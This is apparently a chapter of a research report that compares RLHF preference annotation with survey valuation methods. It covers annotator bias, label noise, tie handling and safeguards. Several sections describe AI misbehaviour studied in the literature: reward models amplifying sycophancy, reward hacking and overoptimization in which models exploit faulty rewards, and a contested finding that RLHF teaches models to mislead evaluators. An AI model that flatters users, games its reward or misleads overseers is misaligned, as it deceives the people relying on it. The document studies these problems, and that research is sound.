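An audit of this kind assumes that annotators' judgments go wrong in much the same ways as survey answers. In several respects an annotator has the easier task, but the same mistake can do far more damage in her work than in a survey:

| Feature | Valuation survey | Human feedback | Effect on the validity problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A described lake or species | A response on the screen | Lighter |
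| What the answer costs them | A payment, usually imagined, from a limited budget | Nothing | Lighter for totals, heavier for trade-offs |
| Whose preference counts | Their own | Often that of unknown users | Lighter under a clear guideline, heavier without one |
| Outside standard | Rarely available | Available for some responses | Lighter |
| Number of tasks | One vote, or a few choices | Hundreds or more | Mixed |
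| Result needed | A total in dollars | An ordering that holds for new responses | Lighter for the total, heavier for new cases |
| Use of the result | An agency reads an estimate | A developer trains a model to score highly | Much heavier |

### A text on the screen

An annotator can read both responses she is comparing, while a household voting on the escort ships had to imagine a spill, a program and a coast it would probably never visit. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that much preference data records preferences, but even they concede that comparing two concrete outputs can be more direct than answering an abstract question. The annotator also has no reason to doubt that the responses exist, whereas many survey respondents doubt that a program will work.

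But the rater sees only the text, not what happens to the person who follows it. To judge advice about a mortgage, she has to imagine its consequences, much as the household imagined the spill. Her advantage over the survey respondent is therefore greatest for spelling and tone, which she can judge from the text alone.

Nobody asks annotators what they would pay, so they can't overstate it. But without a budget, they also don't have to weigh one thing against another. They can choose the longer response in every pair without giving anything up, although future users will have to spend time reading longer responses.

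Some responses are also demonstrably wrong, so a developer can measure how often annotators miss the error. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project that combined human and AI labeling, found that people working alone did worse than language models guided by humans, mainly on objective tasks.

### Inspectors and consumers

Respondents to valuation surveys report their own preferences, but annotators often apply a guideline on behalf of people they will never meet. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views.

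Developers have used both. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Anthropic largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, while OpenAI selected labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers. OpenAI also collects choices from real consumers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses to their own question and asks them to pick one.

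What disagreement among annotators means depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, in which annotators extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a joke acceptable and 40 call it offensive. If they are extending the developer's judgment, the 40 may have misapplied the guideline, and the developer can overrule them. If they are providing evidence about public opinion, the 40 percent is a finding that the reward model should preserve. If they have authority, the majority may decide, provided that the annotators were a representative sample and the developer agreed to be bound by the result.

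Inspectors' labels are easier to validate, because the developer can compare them with its own. For consumers, Coyne argues, low agreement is not a sign of failure, because people's preferences differ. The problem gets worse when a developer mixes the roles, for instance by asking annotators which response they prefer and then dismissing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

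A consumer knows what she needed from a response, but she may also believe the false claim that the response should correct, which would leave her poorly placed to reward the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that models will become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses. They have not tested this, and a fair test would have to compare prompt writers with other judges on the same prompts.

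### Practice and fatigue

Each respondent to the Swiss wastewater survey made six choices. An annotator may make that many early in a single working day, so she has time to learn the guideline and get feedback, but also to get bored or change her standards.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused figure of speech in research papers, shows such a change. Two annotators labeled examples in random order, in two batches, with 80 hidden repeats each. One kept the original label for 61 of the repeats and the other for 67. One annotator found 5.6 percent of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a change of standard between days explains the rise better than gradual fatigue does.

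Because the order was random, the change affected all groups of examples alike and left comparisons between groups mostly intact. Pairwise comparisons are similarly protected because the annotator judges both responses in the same mood, but this doesn't help if a tired annotator starts choosing whichever response looks more thorough. Direct evidence on fatigue is poor. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell more slowly over a session with its own labeling method than with binary choices, but it had only five annotators per method.

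### A total or an ordering

If every household in the Alaska survey had doubled its stated value, the damage estimate would have doubled too. Training a reward model does not require such a total. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that ranking responses in their true order is enough for training to improve the model. This result removes much of what economists worry about under hypothetical bias, but developers still need to know how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another, a need Whitfill and Slocum identified.

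The ordering also has to hold for responses that nobody has judged. A survey about one lake only has to value that lake, while training a reward model is like surveying people about ten lakes and then having to rank ten thousand others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that how efficiently a reward model can learn depends on the data's margin (how far preferences are from an even split) and connectivity (how well chains of comparisons link the responses). If annotators compare long answers only with long answers and short ones only with short ones, the labels can't show which length is better.

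### Random errors and shared ones

The largest difference is that developers optimize a model against the answers. Its effect depends on the kind of error the answers contain.

Suppose 70 percent of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that 20 percent of all labels flip at random. The share of labels favoring A is then

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

A still wins, but the developer needs about three times as many judgments to be equally sure of it.

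In experiments, reward models also tolerate a lot of labeling error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of its training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 50 percent. The models scored 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized, 75.7 percent with half, and 53.2 percent with all of them. Shifting the grades systematically, as a harsh or generous grader would, made almost no difference.

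Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. If 60 percent of labels flip on some difficult kind of question, the true 70 percent preference for A appears as 46 percent in the labels, and B wins. The paper estimates error rates of 1.4 to 47.8 percent in public datasets, but these estimates depend on the standard used to judge the labels, because most comparisons have no true answer.

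Now suppose the annotators make no random errors but share a liking for length. A is better by 0.4 in Bradley–Terry score, and B gains 0.6 because it is longer. The chance that an annotator chooses B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.6 - 0.4)}} = 0.55$$

The chance that the majority favors the worse response rises with the number of judgments, from about 82 percent with 100 to 99.9 percent with 1,000.

### How training enlarges a small lead

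In a survey report, a 55–45 split would remain a 55–45 split. A developer who trains a model on it is not trying to reproduce the split, because training favors whatever scores higher. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for the result of ideal training:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the chance that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the chance after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. Suppose the original model writes responses like A and responses like B equally often, and that B's lead in the reward is the 0.2 from the example:

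| Strength of optimization ($\beta$) | Share of responses like B after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A preference that showed up in 55 percent of labels has become something the model does nearly every time.

Shapira and colleagues tested this mechanism on prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a model write N ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. As N rose, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

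Optimization therefore strengthens good tendencies as well as bad ones. The measured share applies to prompts built around a mistake rather than to everyday use, and the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training. But the change went in the direction the reward gap predicted.

### Overoptimization

Even a reward model trained on unbiased labels makes some errors, because its data are limited. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for the highest score favors both. Beyond some point, further optimization raises the score while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

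Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the pattern they found as a formula. Leaving out the constant, the gain in true reward is

$$\text{gain} = a\sqrt{K} - bK$$

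where $K$ is the divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the model's responses from the original ones. For best-of-N, $K$ is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With the made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, choosing the best of 4 responses gives a gain of 0.64, and the best of 148 gives 1.00. The best of 8,192 gives only 0.83, though its score from the smaller reward model would be the highest of the three.

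The problem persists in newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in RLHF, in methods without a separate reward model, and in best-of-N. With DPO, it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites mixed evidence on the effect of scale. It reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimizes less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods like DPO, but also that more capable systems often exploit a faulty reward more thoroughly, getting a higher score but a worse true result.

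How much do extra comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer and test it. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Optimizing harder helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, the developer needs more data to improve further, but because a logarithm grows slowly, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 22 percent.

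In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained reward models of three smaller sizes on those labels. The highest true reward they could reach followed the predicted curve closely, and only a little less closely when they added noise that reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The noise mostly reversed labels on pairs whose responses were close in quality, where errors do less harm than on pairs with a clearly better response.

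These experiments leave out the main threat to validity because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it scores long answers higher, then long answers count as better, and the true reward keeps rising as the trained model grows wordier. The curves show how far optimization can go wrong even when the annotator is always right about what matters, and the biases that human annotators share add to that error.

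### Why surveys may be the wrong model

A developer could object that surveys are hard for reasons that don't apply to annotation. Respondents put a price on something they have never bought, and the agency can't build the program, see how people like it and ask again. A developer can train a model, find its bad habits and collect new comparisons aimed at them. The developer can also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, so that an imperfect reward model still does more good than harm. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of correction is limited because the finished model's performance is measured late and reflects the work of all the annotators, so developers learn little from it about which labels were at fault.

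The objection is stronger now that a well-known warning about RLHF has failed to replicate. Wen and colleagues had reported that RLHF taught models to persuade people of wrong answers without making the models more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the software had cut the stories in the reading task so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded.

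They repeated one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, although the model no longer lost accuracy as it gained reward.

The replication greatly weakens the original finding as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it included no human evaluators, so it does not show that people would have judged the new model's answers correctly. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, and sometimes it is. An annotator who compares two summaries without reading the document is in the same position as that reward model. The replication suggests that feedback improves accuracy when the judge has what is needed to recognize a correct answer.

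Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that deployed systems have misled people, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than annotators. On that view, the main risk comes from user feedback, and a developer who relies on well-informed annotators faces less risk.

### Why surveys may be too mild a model

The Alaska survey did not adapt to the people answering it. A closer parallel to RLHF would be a contractor who could redesign the escort-ship program ten thousand times, describe each version to a simulated voter built from the survey answers, and build whichever version won the most votes. If voters responded to attractive photographs or a reassuring tone, the winning version would have plenty of both. The NOAA panel set its standards for a fixed program, so a questionnaire that met them could still fail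 badly when its answers were used to search for a winning design.

Checks that catch careless annotators would miss shared biases, the errors that matter most here, because people who share a bias agree with each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could create such a bias. If many annotators have spent weeks reviewing distressing material, they might all begin to favor more emotionally intense responses, and averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. The paper offers this as a hypothesis without new data, and the public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing responses.

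Each argument is right about a different kind of error. Random inconsistency matters less for a large preference dataset than it would for a person's vote on a tax, even though it looks alarming in a retest. A small bias that most annotators share matters much more. The developer can try again, but that helps only with biases that a later test can detect, and they are easier to detect in arithmetic than in advice to a grieving user.

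### When AI judges replace people

An AI judge can read a long document in seconds, and developers can ask it the same question a hundred times at little cost. Repeating the question reduces random error, which already does less harm to training than other kinds of error.

Replacing many annotators with one AI judge can make shared errors worse. Suppose 1,000 annotators each have a personal leaning for or against lists that typically shifts their scores by 0.5. If the leanings are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average shift is about 0.02. If a single AI judge has a leaning of 0.5, the full shift applies to every label.

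Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that their labels match human preferences. On 300 pairs of responses in *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, well above the agreement among people. They agreed with people around 80 percent of the time in many cases, and 90 percent at most. *TaP* takes this as a sign that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. In one experiment, AI judges shared a preference for flattery that was far stronger than people's.

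Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules or by other models, which could avoid annotators' biases. This works only if the model acting as judge did not learn the same biases from human preference data. Accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to show that a judge will work well in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes a judge's accuracy from the quality of the model trained with it, because training produces responses that no fixed test contains.

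An AI judge also can't be a consumer. It never needs the recipe or the legal advice it compares, so it can only apply a guideline or predict what people would say. It could fill the first two of Coyne's three roles, but it has no claim to represent the public. Its predictions about people's preferences are right only if they match what people prefer, so a developer still has to ask some people to check them. The developer then faces the same problems of asking them well, though for fewer comparisons.

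## Trials of safeguards, and which of them transfer

Survey designers can try to get better answers by adding a warning, an oath, a question about certainty or an extra answer option. Economists have tested several of these additions against real payments. Most aim to stop people overstating what they would pay. Annotators can't make that mistake because nobody asks them for money, so a developer has to check whether annotators make the mistake that a safeguard corrects.

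The 2017 guidance by Johnston and colleagues is the closest economists have to a common position. It draws on the published literature and on written comments from more than two dozen people and groups, and MARBEFES still referred survey designers to it in 2026. For most ways of encouraging truthful answers, Johnston and colleagues found the evidence mixed or limited, and they knew of no research on combining two of them. They preferred to make the question consequential and the payment binding.

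### Warnings about hypothetical bias

Before the valuation question, researchers use a warning script to tell respondents that people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, and to ask them to avoid this. Economists call the script cheap talk, a game theory term for statements that are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff.

*Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Taylor and Cummings, 1999) introduced the method in laboratory votes on contributions to good causes. The script was eight paragraphs long, according to Koford's *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*. Groups who heard it voted much like groups whose votes were binding.

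Later trials were less consistent. John List (2001), in *Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?*, auctioned a sports card at a collectors' show and found that a warning worked on ordinary collectors but not on professional dealers. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and found that warnings lowered stated values by about 20 percent on average.

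Whether a 20 percent cut is the right amount depends on how large the bias was. Suppose a good is really worth $100 to people. If they overstate by 35 percent, the median in Murphy and colleagues' data, the cut brings $135 down to $108. If they state double the true value, it brings $200 down to only $160. If they weren't overstating at all, the script makes their answers wrong by lowering them from $100 to $80. A trial without a paying group can show that a script lowered the answers, but it can't show whether they became more accurate.

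Johnston and colleagues also worry that a script stressing that the question is hypothetical may convince people their answers don't matter, and that a script about payment makes people think about cost at the expense of everything else. The method is still in use, and *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) is a review of it.

A developer could replace the warning about money with one about a shortcut that annotators take, such as "People often choose the longer response even when it is no better." The second worry would still apply, because annotators who hear this may start marking long responses down. To find out, the developer could give the warning to a random half of the annotators and check them with hidden comparisons of two kinds:

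| | Correct when the longer response is better | Correct when the shorter response is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Warning that helps | 82% | 76% | 79% |
| Warning that reverses the bias | 62% | 88% | 75% |

These made-up figures illustrate why the developer needs hidden comparisons where the longer response is correct as well as ones where the shorter response is correct. If the shorter response were correct in all of them, the warning that only reversed the bias would look the most effective.

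### Oaths

In *Preference Elicitation Under Oath*, Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues (2013) asked people to swear on their honor to answer honestly before bidding in an auction. In some auctions, the researchers told each bidder what the item was worth to them in cash, so the researchers knew what an honest bid would be. Bidders under oath bid closer to that amount than bidders who took no oath, including those who paid real money.

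In other auctions, people bid to protect dolphins. The oath lowered the highest bids, and fewer people bid zero as a way of opting out. This pattern is more encouraging than a general drop in bids, because an oath that only made people cautious should not have turned zeros into positive amounts.

Johnston and colleagues remain wary of oaths because nobody knows exactly how they work, and they may affect answers in unintended ways. The researchers cite work suggesting that an oath mainly increases commitment and attention. Some studies also exclude people who refuse to take the oath, which may leave an unusual sample.

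An oath can't fix the sincere mistakes that cause much of the damage in preference data. An annotator who misses a confidently stated error already believes she is answering honestly. An oath might make her read more carefully, but Jacquemet and colleagues' experiment was short, and the effect might fade if she works for weeks. A developer could test this by having a random half of the annotators take an oath and comparing the two halves on golden questions in the first and last weeks.

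### Asking people how certain they are

In a certainty follow-up, people who say yes to a price then rate how sure they are, often from 1 to 10. The researcher counts only the more certain answers as yes and changes the rest to no. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay $30:

| Lowest certainty counted as yes | Yes votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 8 | 36 |
| 10 | 17 |

If 37 out of 100 similar people pay when the offer is real, a cutoff of 8 is about right. But the researcher can't make a real offer for something like the escort ships, so she can't know which row to use.

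Penn and Hu's 2018 meta-analysis found that certainty follow-ups significantly reduced hypothetical bias, by an estimated 99 percent. Their 2023 paper, *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that the method can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it. Penn and Hu called for more studies with binding payments.

Koford's adjustment for certainty cut willingness to pay to between a quarter and a third of its original level. Correcting for the median bias that Murphy and colleagues found would leave about 74 percent, so Koford's adjustment was probably too strong unless the people in that survey overstated far more than usual.

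A large correction is also easy to produce. *Contingent valuation responses and hypothetical bias* (2012) reports that, in a survey in Chiang Mai, Thailand, counting only yes answers with a certainty of 8 or more gave a significantly different average from counting every yes answer. Discarding yes answers can only lower the average, so the difference is little evidence that the new figure is more accurate.

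Koford also found that people who heard a warning script and still said yes were more certain of their answers. A cutoff of 8 would therefore remove fewer yes votes after a script than without one, so researchers who use both can't assume each will have its usual effect.

Changing an uncertain yes to a no makes sense when people tend to overstate their willingness to pay. In a pairwise comparison, an uncertain vote for response A is not evidence for response B, so developers have no similar reason to switch the vote. They could record a tie, give the vote less weight, or use it to find prompts that need a specialist. They should also test the confidence question on a random half of the annotators first, because asking AI annotators how confident they were changed their labels.

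A grade such as "slightly better" is a poor measure of certainty because it also reflects the size of the difference. An annotator can be sure that one response is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without being able to check.

### Telling people that their answers count

Johnston and colleagues recommend making a survey consequential by telling people who is funding it and what will happen to the results. In their 2018 analysis, Penn and Hu estimated that such statements reduce hypothetical bias by 95 percent. The Quebec tree-planting experiment also supports using them, but less strongly.

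The statement should also be true. Johnston and colleagues warn against deception that could harm respondents, distort the results or make them unusable for decisions. A company that tells annotators "your answers will shape our next model" shouldn't then use the data only for an internal demonstration.

A single label has so little effect on a large model that telling annotators the truth about how their labels affect training may not motivate them. The developer could make some choices matter more directly by sending the winning response to the person who wrote the prompt in, say, one randomly chosen comparison out of 50. Annotators would then know that someone might rely on the response they picked. But someone would have to screen the responses for danger first, and annotators might become too cautious and choose vague answers to avoid blame.

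It is simpler to ask people about their own requests, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. They know what they needed, though they don't have to act on the answer.

### Reminders of budgets and substitutes

A budget reminder tells respondents that money spent on escort ships can't be spent on anything else. A reminder of substitutes mentions similar goods, such as the undamaged coasts that the NOAA panel wanted respondents to consider. *A Bayesian Examination of Information and Uncertainty in Contingent Valuation* treats such reminders as information that people combine with what they already believe. On this view, a budget reminder shouldn't change the answer of someone who had already thought about her budget.

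The trials don't show how well reminders work by themselves. Murphy and colleagues grouped them with warning scripts, certainty adjustments and laboratory corrections. In one version of the analysis, real payments for a given stated amount were about 34 percent higher in studies that used any of these methods. The figure fell to 13 percent, and was no longer statistically significant, when they replaced a variable for student participants with one for group settings.

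Annotators don't spend money, but the responses they choose can take up users' time. An instruction such as "the user has one minute to read this" would make length a disadvantage. Unlike a warning about length, it describes the user's situation and lets the annotator decide what that implies. It would be wrong for users who want a thorough answer, so the time limit should come from the prompt or from what the developer knows about the users.

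### Declining to choose

People may avoid a choice because they need more time, have no opinion, feel torn, like both options equally or don't understand. The NOAA panel wanted surveys to offer a "no answer" option for them. Johnston and colleagues partly disagree. They say designers need not always offer the option, because some people use it to avoid thinking, but a survey on a sensitive topic may need it for ethical reasons.

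In the cited yes/no studies, removing the option to abstain hardly changed the results, because most of the people who would have used it voted no. This depends on "no" being a natural fallback that keeps things as they are. An annotator choosing between two poems has no such fallback, so she may pick at random or choose the one with better formatting, and a reward model will be trained on that choice as if it were a preference.

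Many annotators use a middle option when they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that remained after quality checks (18 percent) were "about the same." But the ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't represent a tie, so developers often discard those answers.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, tested a way to keep them. They added a threshold, $\alpha$, to the formula. If $d$ is the difference between the scores of responses A and B, then

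$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-\alpha)}}, \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d+\alpha}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal scores, each response wins 38 percent of the time and 24 percent of comparisons are ties. If A scores 1.39 more, it wins 71 percent of the time, B wins 13 percent, and ties fall to 16 percent. During training, a recorded tie pulls the two scores together. Ordinary DPO would treat one of the two responses as the winner and push them apart.

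Guo and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent were ties, and trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO on 1,500 new pairs from the same source and on an outside benchmark. They also report that the trained models did better on a conversation test.

This is one of the few trials here to test the trained model as well as the labels, but its evidence about annotators is limited. The researchers counted a pair as tied when GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, so no person chose "tie." Their method also beat DPO on data without ties, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from the threshold itself. To test the tie button, researchers could give it to a random half of the annotators, train a model on each half's judgments, and compare the models.

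A tie can also hide important differences. A rater could choose "about the same" for two excellent recipes or for two that would make someone ill. Arena lets voters say that both responses are bad, which an ordering can't show because reward scores have no natural zero. The developer can then have someone write a good answer. "Can't judge" needs to be a separate option because the developer would handle it differently, such as by sending the pair to an expert.

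Extra buttons, such as "can't judge", also give annotators more ways to avoid effort. If annotators press "can't judge" on 5 percent of easy questions with known answers and 40 percent of tax questions, they probably lack the knowledge to judge tax advice. If they press it equally often on both, they are probably saving time.

### Interviews, pilots and training

Johnston and colleagues consider it essential to interview people before launching a survey. They suggest at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more for unfamiliar goods. People in a group influence each other, so designers should also interview people one at a time. A pilot survey then shows whether people skip questions and gives designers a first test of their analysis. Designers should recruit from the population they mean to survey, and record what they changed and why.

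The evidence for pretesting survey questions comes mainly from experience, because few researchers would knowingly run a confusing survey to measure how much the confusion distorts the answers. Pretesting transfers easily to human feedback, since an annotator can misread "helpful" just as a respondent can misread "protected." A developer could watch ten annotators think aloud over 20 comparisons each, rewrite the instructions, and repeat the exercise with ten others. Both groups should be the kind of annotators the vendor will supply, because the company's own researchers already know what the question is supposed to mean.

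Unlike interviews, training changes the annotators as well as the question. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback on their comparisons of summaries. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. That is about as much agreement as a developer could expect, but the project had no untrained group for comparison.

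Agreement with the developer is also the right goal only when annotators are applying the developer's guideline. If the developer wants to know what the public likes, training annotators to agree with its staff removes that information. Even when annotators are applying a guideline, better agreement doesn't guarantee a better model, as the driving game showed.

### Asking for reasons

Valuation surveys often end with questions meant to identify protests and confusion. Johnston and colleagues say designers should decide the purpose of each question in advance and test it in interviews. Even then, the answers don't identify protesters reliably.

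An annotator could answer a short follow-up question on a random tenth of comparisons, with options such as "I couldn't check the facts" and "the prompt shouldn't have been answered." This would reveal the protests that a forced choice hides. The question should come after she submits her choice, because seeing it first can change what she chooses.

Asking people to write down reasons for their judgments can make those judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of experts. Among students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons have little to do with what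 they like.

Asking raters for reasons is more promising for factual comparisons than for matters of taste, such as jam or poems, because someone who has to name an error in a technical answer must look for one. A developer could ask for "the sentence that decided it" instead of an essay. Raters would spend less time, and an expert could check whether that sentence is true.

### Attention checks

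Golden questions revealed annotators' behavior better than attention checks in Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiments, but either kind of check can exclude careful people by mistake. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 annotators, of whom 100 skim. Skimmers fail each check 40 percent of the time and careful annotators 3 percent of the time. After three checks:

| Rule | Skimmers excluded | Careful annotators excluded |
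|---|---|---|
| Exclude after one failure | 78 | 79 |
| Exclude after two failures | 35 | 2 |

The stricter rule removes more skimmers, but half of the people it excludes are careful readers. The developer can avoid this trade-off by using more checks. Neither rule catches someone who reads every word and still prefers whichever response sounds more confident.

### Keeping only strong preferences

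Developers often discard weak preferences as well as careless ones. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained only on pairs in which annotators had called one response "better" or "significantly better." Weak preferences are harder to predict. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators on about 81 percent of pairs with the strongest preferences and about 55 percent of pairs with the weakest.

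Filtering out slight preferences and ties raises a reward model's measured accuracy even if the model hasn't improved, because it removes the hardest test questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 530 judgments, 382 of them slight preferences and the rest ties. Its model predicted 72.8 percent of the remaining choices, compared with 59.6 percent for an AI judge without training. That comparison is fair because both were tested on the same pairs, but it doesn't show whether dropping the other judgments helped.

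The retest in the same study suggests that slight preferences still contain information. It implies score differences of 1.70 for "much better" and 0.88 for "slightly better." If several annotators vote on one pair and their errors are independent, these differences are also the best weights for their votes, so two slight votes for B would roughly cancel one strong vote for A. These weights are rough, but excluding slight preferences gives them a weight of zero, which is probably less accurate.

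### What exclusion removes

Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer response A and 40 prefer B. A third of A's supporters are certain of their choice, compared with three-quarters of B's, so B leads by 30 to 20 among people who are certain. A developer who keeps only the certain answers would train the model to give the less popular response. This can easily happen on a political question where one side feels more strongly than the other.

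Excluding comparisons without a strong preference also changes which topics the model learns about. Suppose a dataset has 800 easy comparisons and 200 contested ones, and annotators express a strong preference on 90 percent of the easy ones and 25 percent of the contested ones. Filtering leaves 720 easy comparisons and 50 contested ones, so the contested share falls from 20 percent to 6.5 percent. The reward model will still score responses to contested prompts, but it will rely mostly on what it learned from easy ones.

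Johnston and colleagues raise the same concern about surveys, noting that researchers have no objective standard for excluding or adjusting answers and that the respondents who remain after exclusions may no longer represent the population. The harm-rating audit, for instance, did not test whether filtering out annotators improved the labels.

Excluding answers is easiest to justify when they contain no judgment at all, as when someone clicks the left-hand response every time. Keeping such answers wastes money and can add bias. But random errors do surprisingly little harm to a reward model, so a developer who removes every doubtful label gains little and risks removing real disagreement too.

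Johnston and colleagues advise analysts to ask whether odd answers only add noise or push the results in one direction. For preference data, the cause of the doubt also matters:

- If an annotator failed several checks, the developer should drop her labels and report how many she dropped.
- If a careful annotator finds two responses close, the developer should record a tie or give her choice less weight. This keeps her and the topic in the data.
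- If annotators disagree because they understand the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Weighting can't help, because the labels answer different questions.
- If careful people understand the question and still disagree, the developer should keep their answers and decide openly whose view the model should follow.

Rewriting is the most expensive of these remedies once collection is under way, because the old and new labels may not measure the same thing. Before combining the two sets, the developer would need some pairs labeled under both versions. This is a good reason to hold interviews before collection starts.

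To compare dropping weak preferences with down-weighting them, a developer could train four reward models: one on all the labels, one on all the labels with weak preferences down-weighted, one on strong preferences only, and one on a random sample the same size as the strong set. The random sample would show how much of any change comes from having less data. The developer would then train a language model with each reward model and have people judge the responses to both contested and easy prompts. The judges should include people who tend to be unsure, because dropping weak preferences would otherwise be judged only by the people it favors.

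### Which safeguards to borrow

The trials support different uses for different safeguards. The first group of safeguards has some direct evidence from preference data, but this evidence is much weaker than a randomized trial on the finished model would be.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Use with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by evidence from annotation** | | |
| Golden questions | They revealed annotators' behavior better than ordinary attention checks | Mix them into normal work, and exclude people only after repeated failures |
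| Training on ties | Guo and colleagues' models improved, though GPT-4's scores defined the ties | Offer a tie option and keep the answers |
| Grades for strength | Reward models predict strong preferences better, and people seem to repeat them more often | Give weak preferences less weight instead of dropping them |
| **Plausible but little tested on annotators** | | |
| Interviews and pilots | Long experience in surveys | Do both before buying most of the data |
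| "Both bad" and "can't judge" | Surveys show that some people use such options to avoid effort | Offer them separately, and compare their use on easy and hard items |
| Annotator training | High agreement in one project, worse results in the driving game | Use it for guidelines, but not to learn what the public likes |
| Follow-ups and written reasons | They can reveal confusion, but giving reasons can change a judgment | Ask after the choice, on a sample |
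| Certainty questions | They can remove hypothetical bias or overcorrect it | Use them to find difficult prompts |
| Statements that answers count | They reduced hypothetical bias in surveys | Tell annotators truthfully how the developer will use their answers |
| Oaths | Bidders under oath were more honest in auctions | Test them against careless reading, not sincere mistakes |
| Warnings about shortcuts | Warnings about money lower stated values by about 20 percent on average | Test for overcorrection in both directions |
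| **Tied to money or public goods** | | |
| Scripts about overstated payments | Mixed results even in surveys | Leave out unless annotators state dollar amounts |
| Reminders of budgets and substitutes | No clear estimate of their separate effect | Leave out, or state the user's time limit instead |
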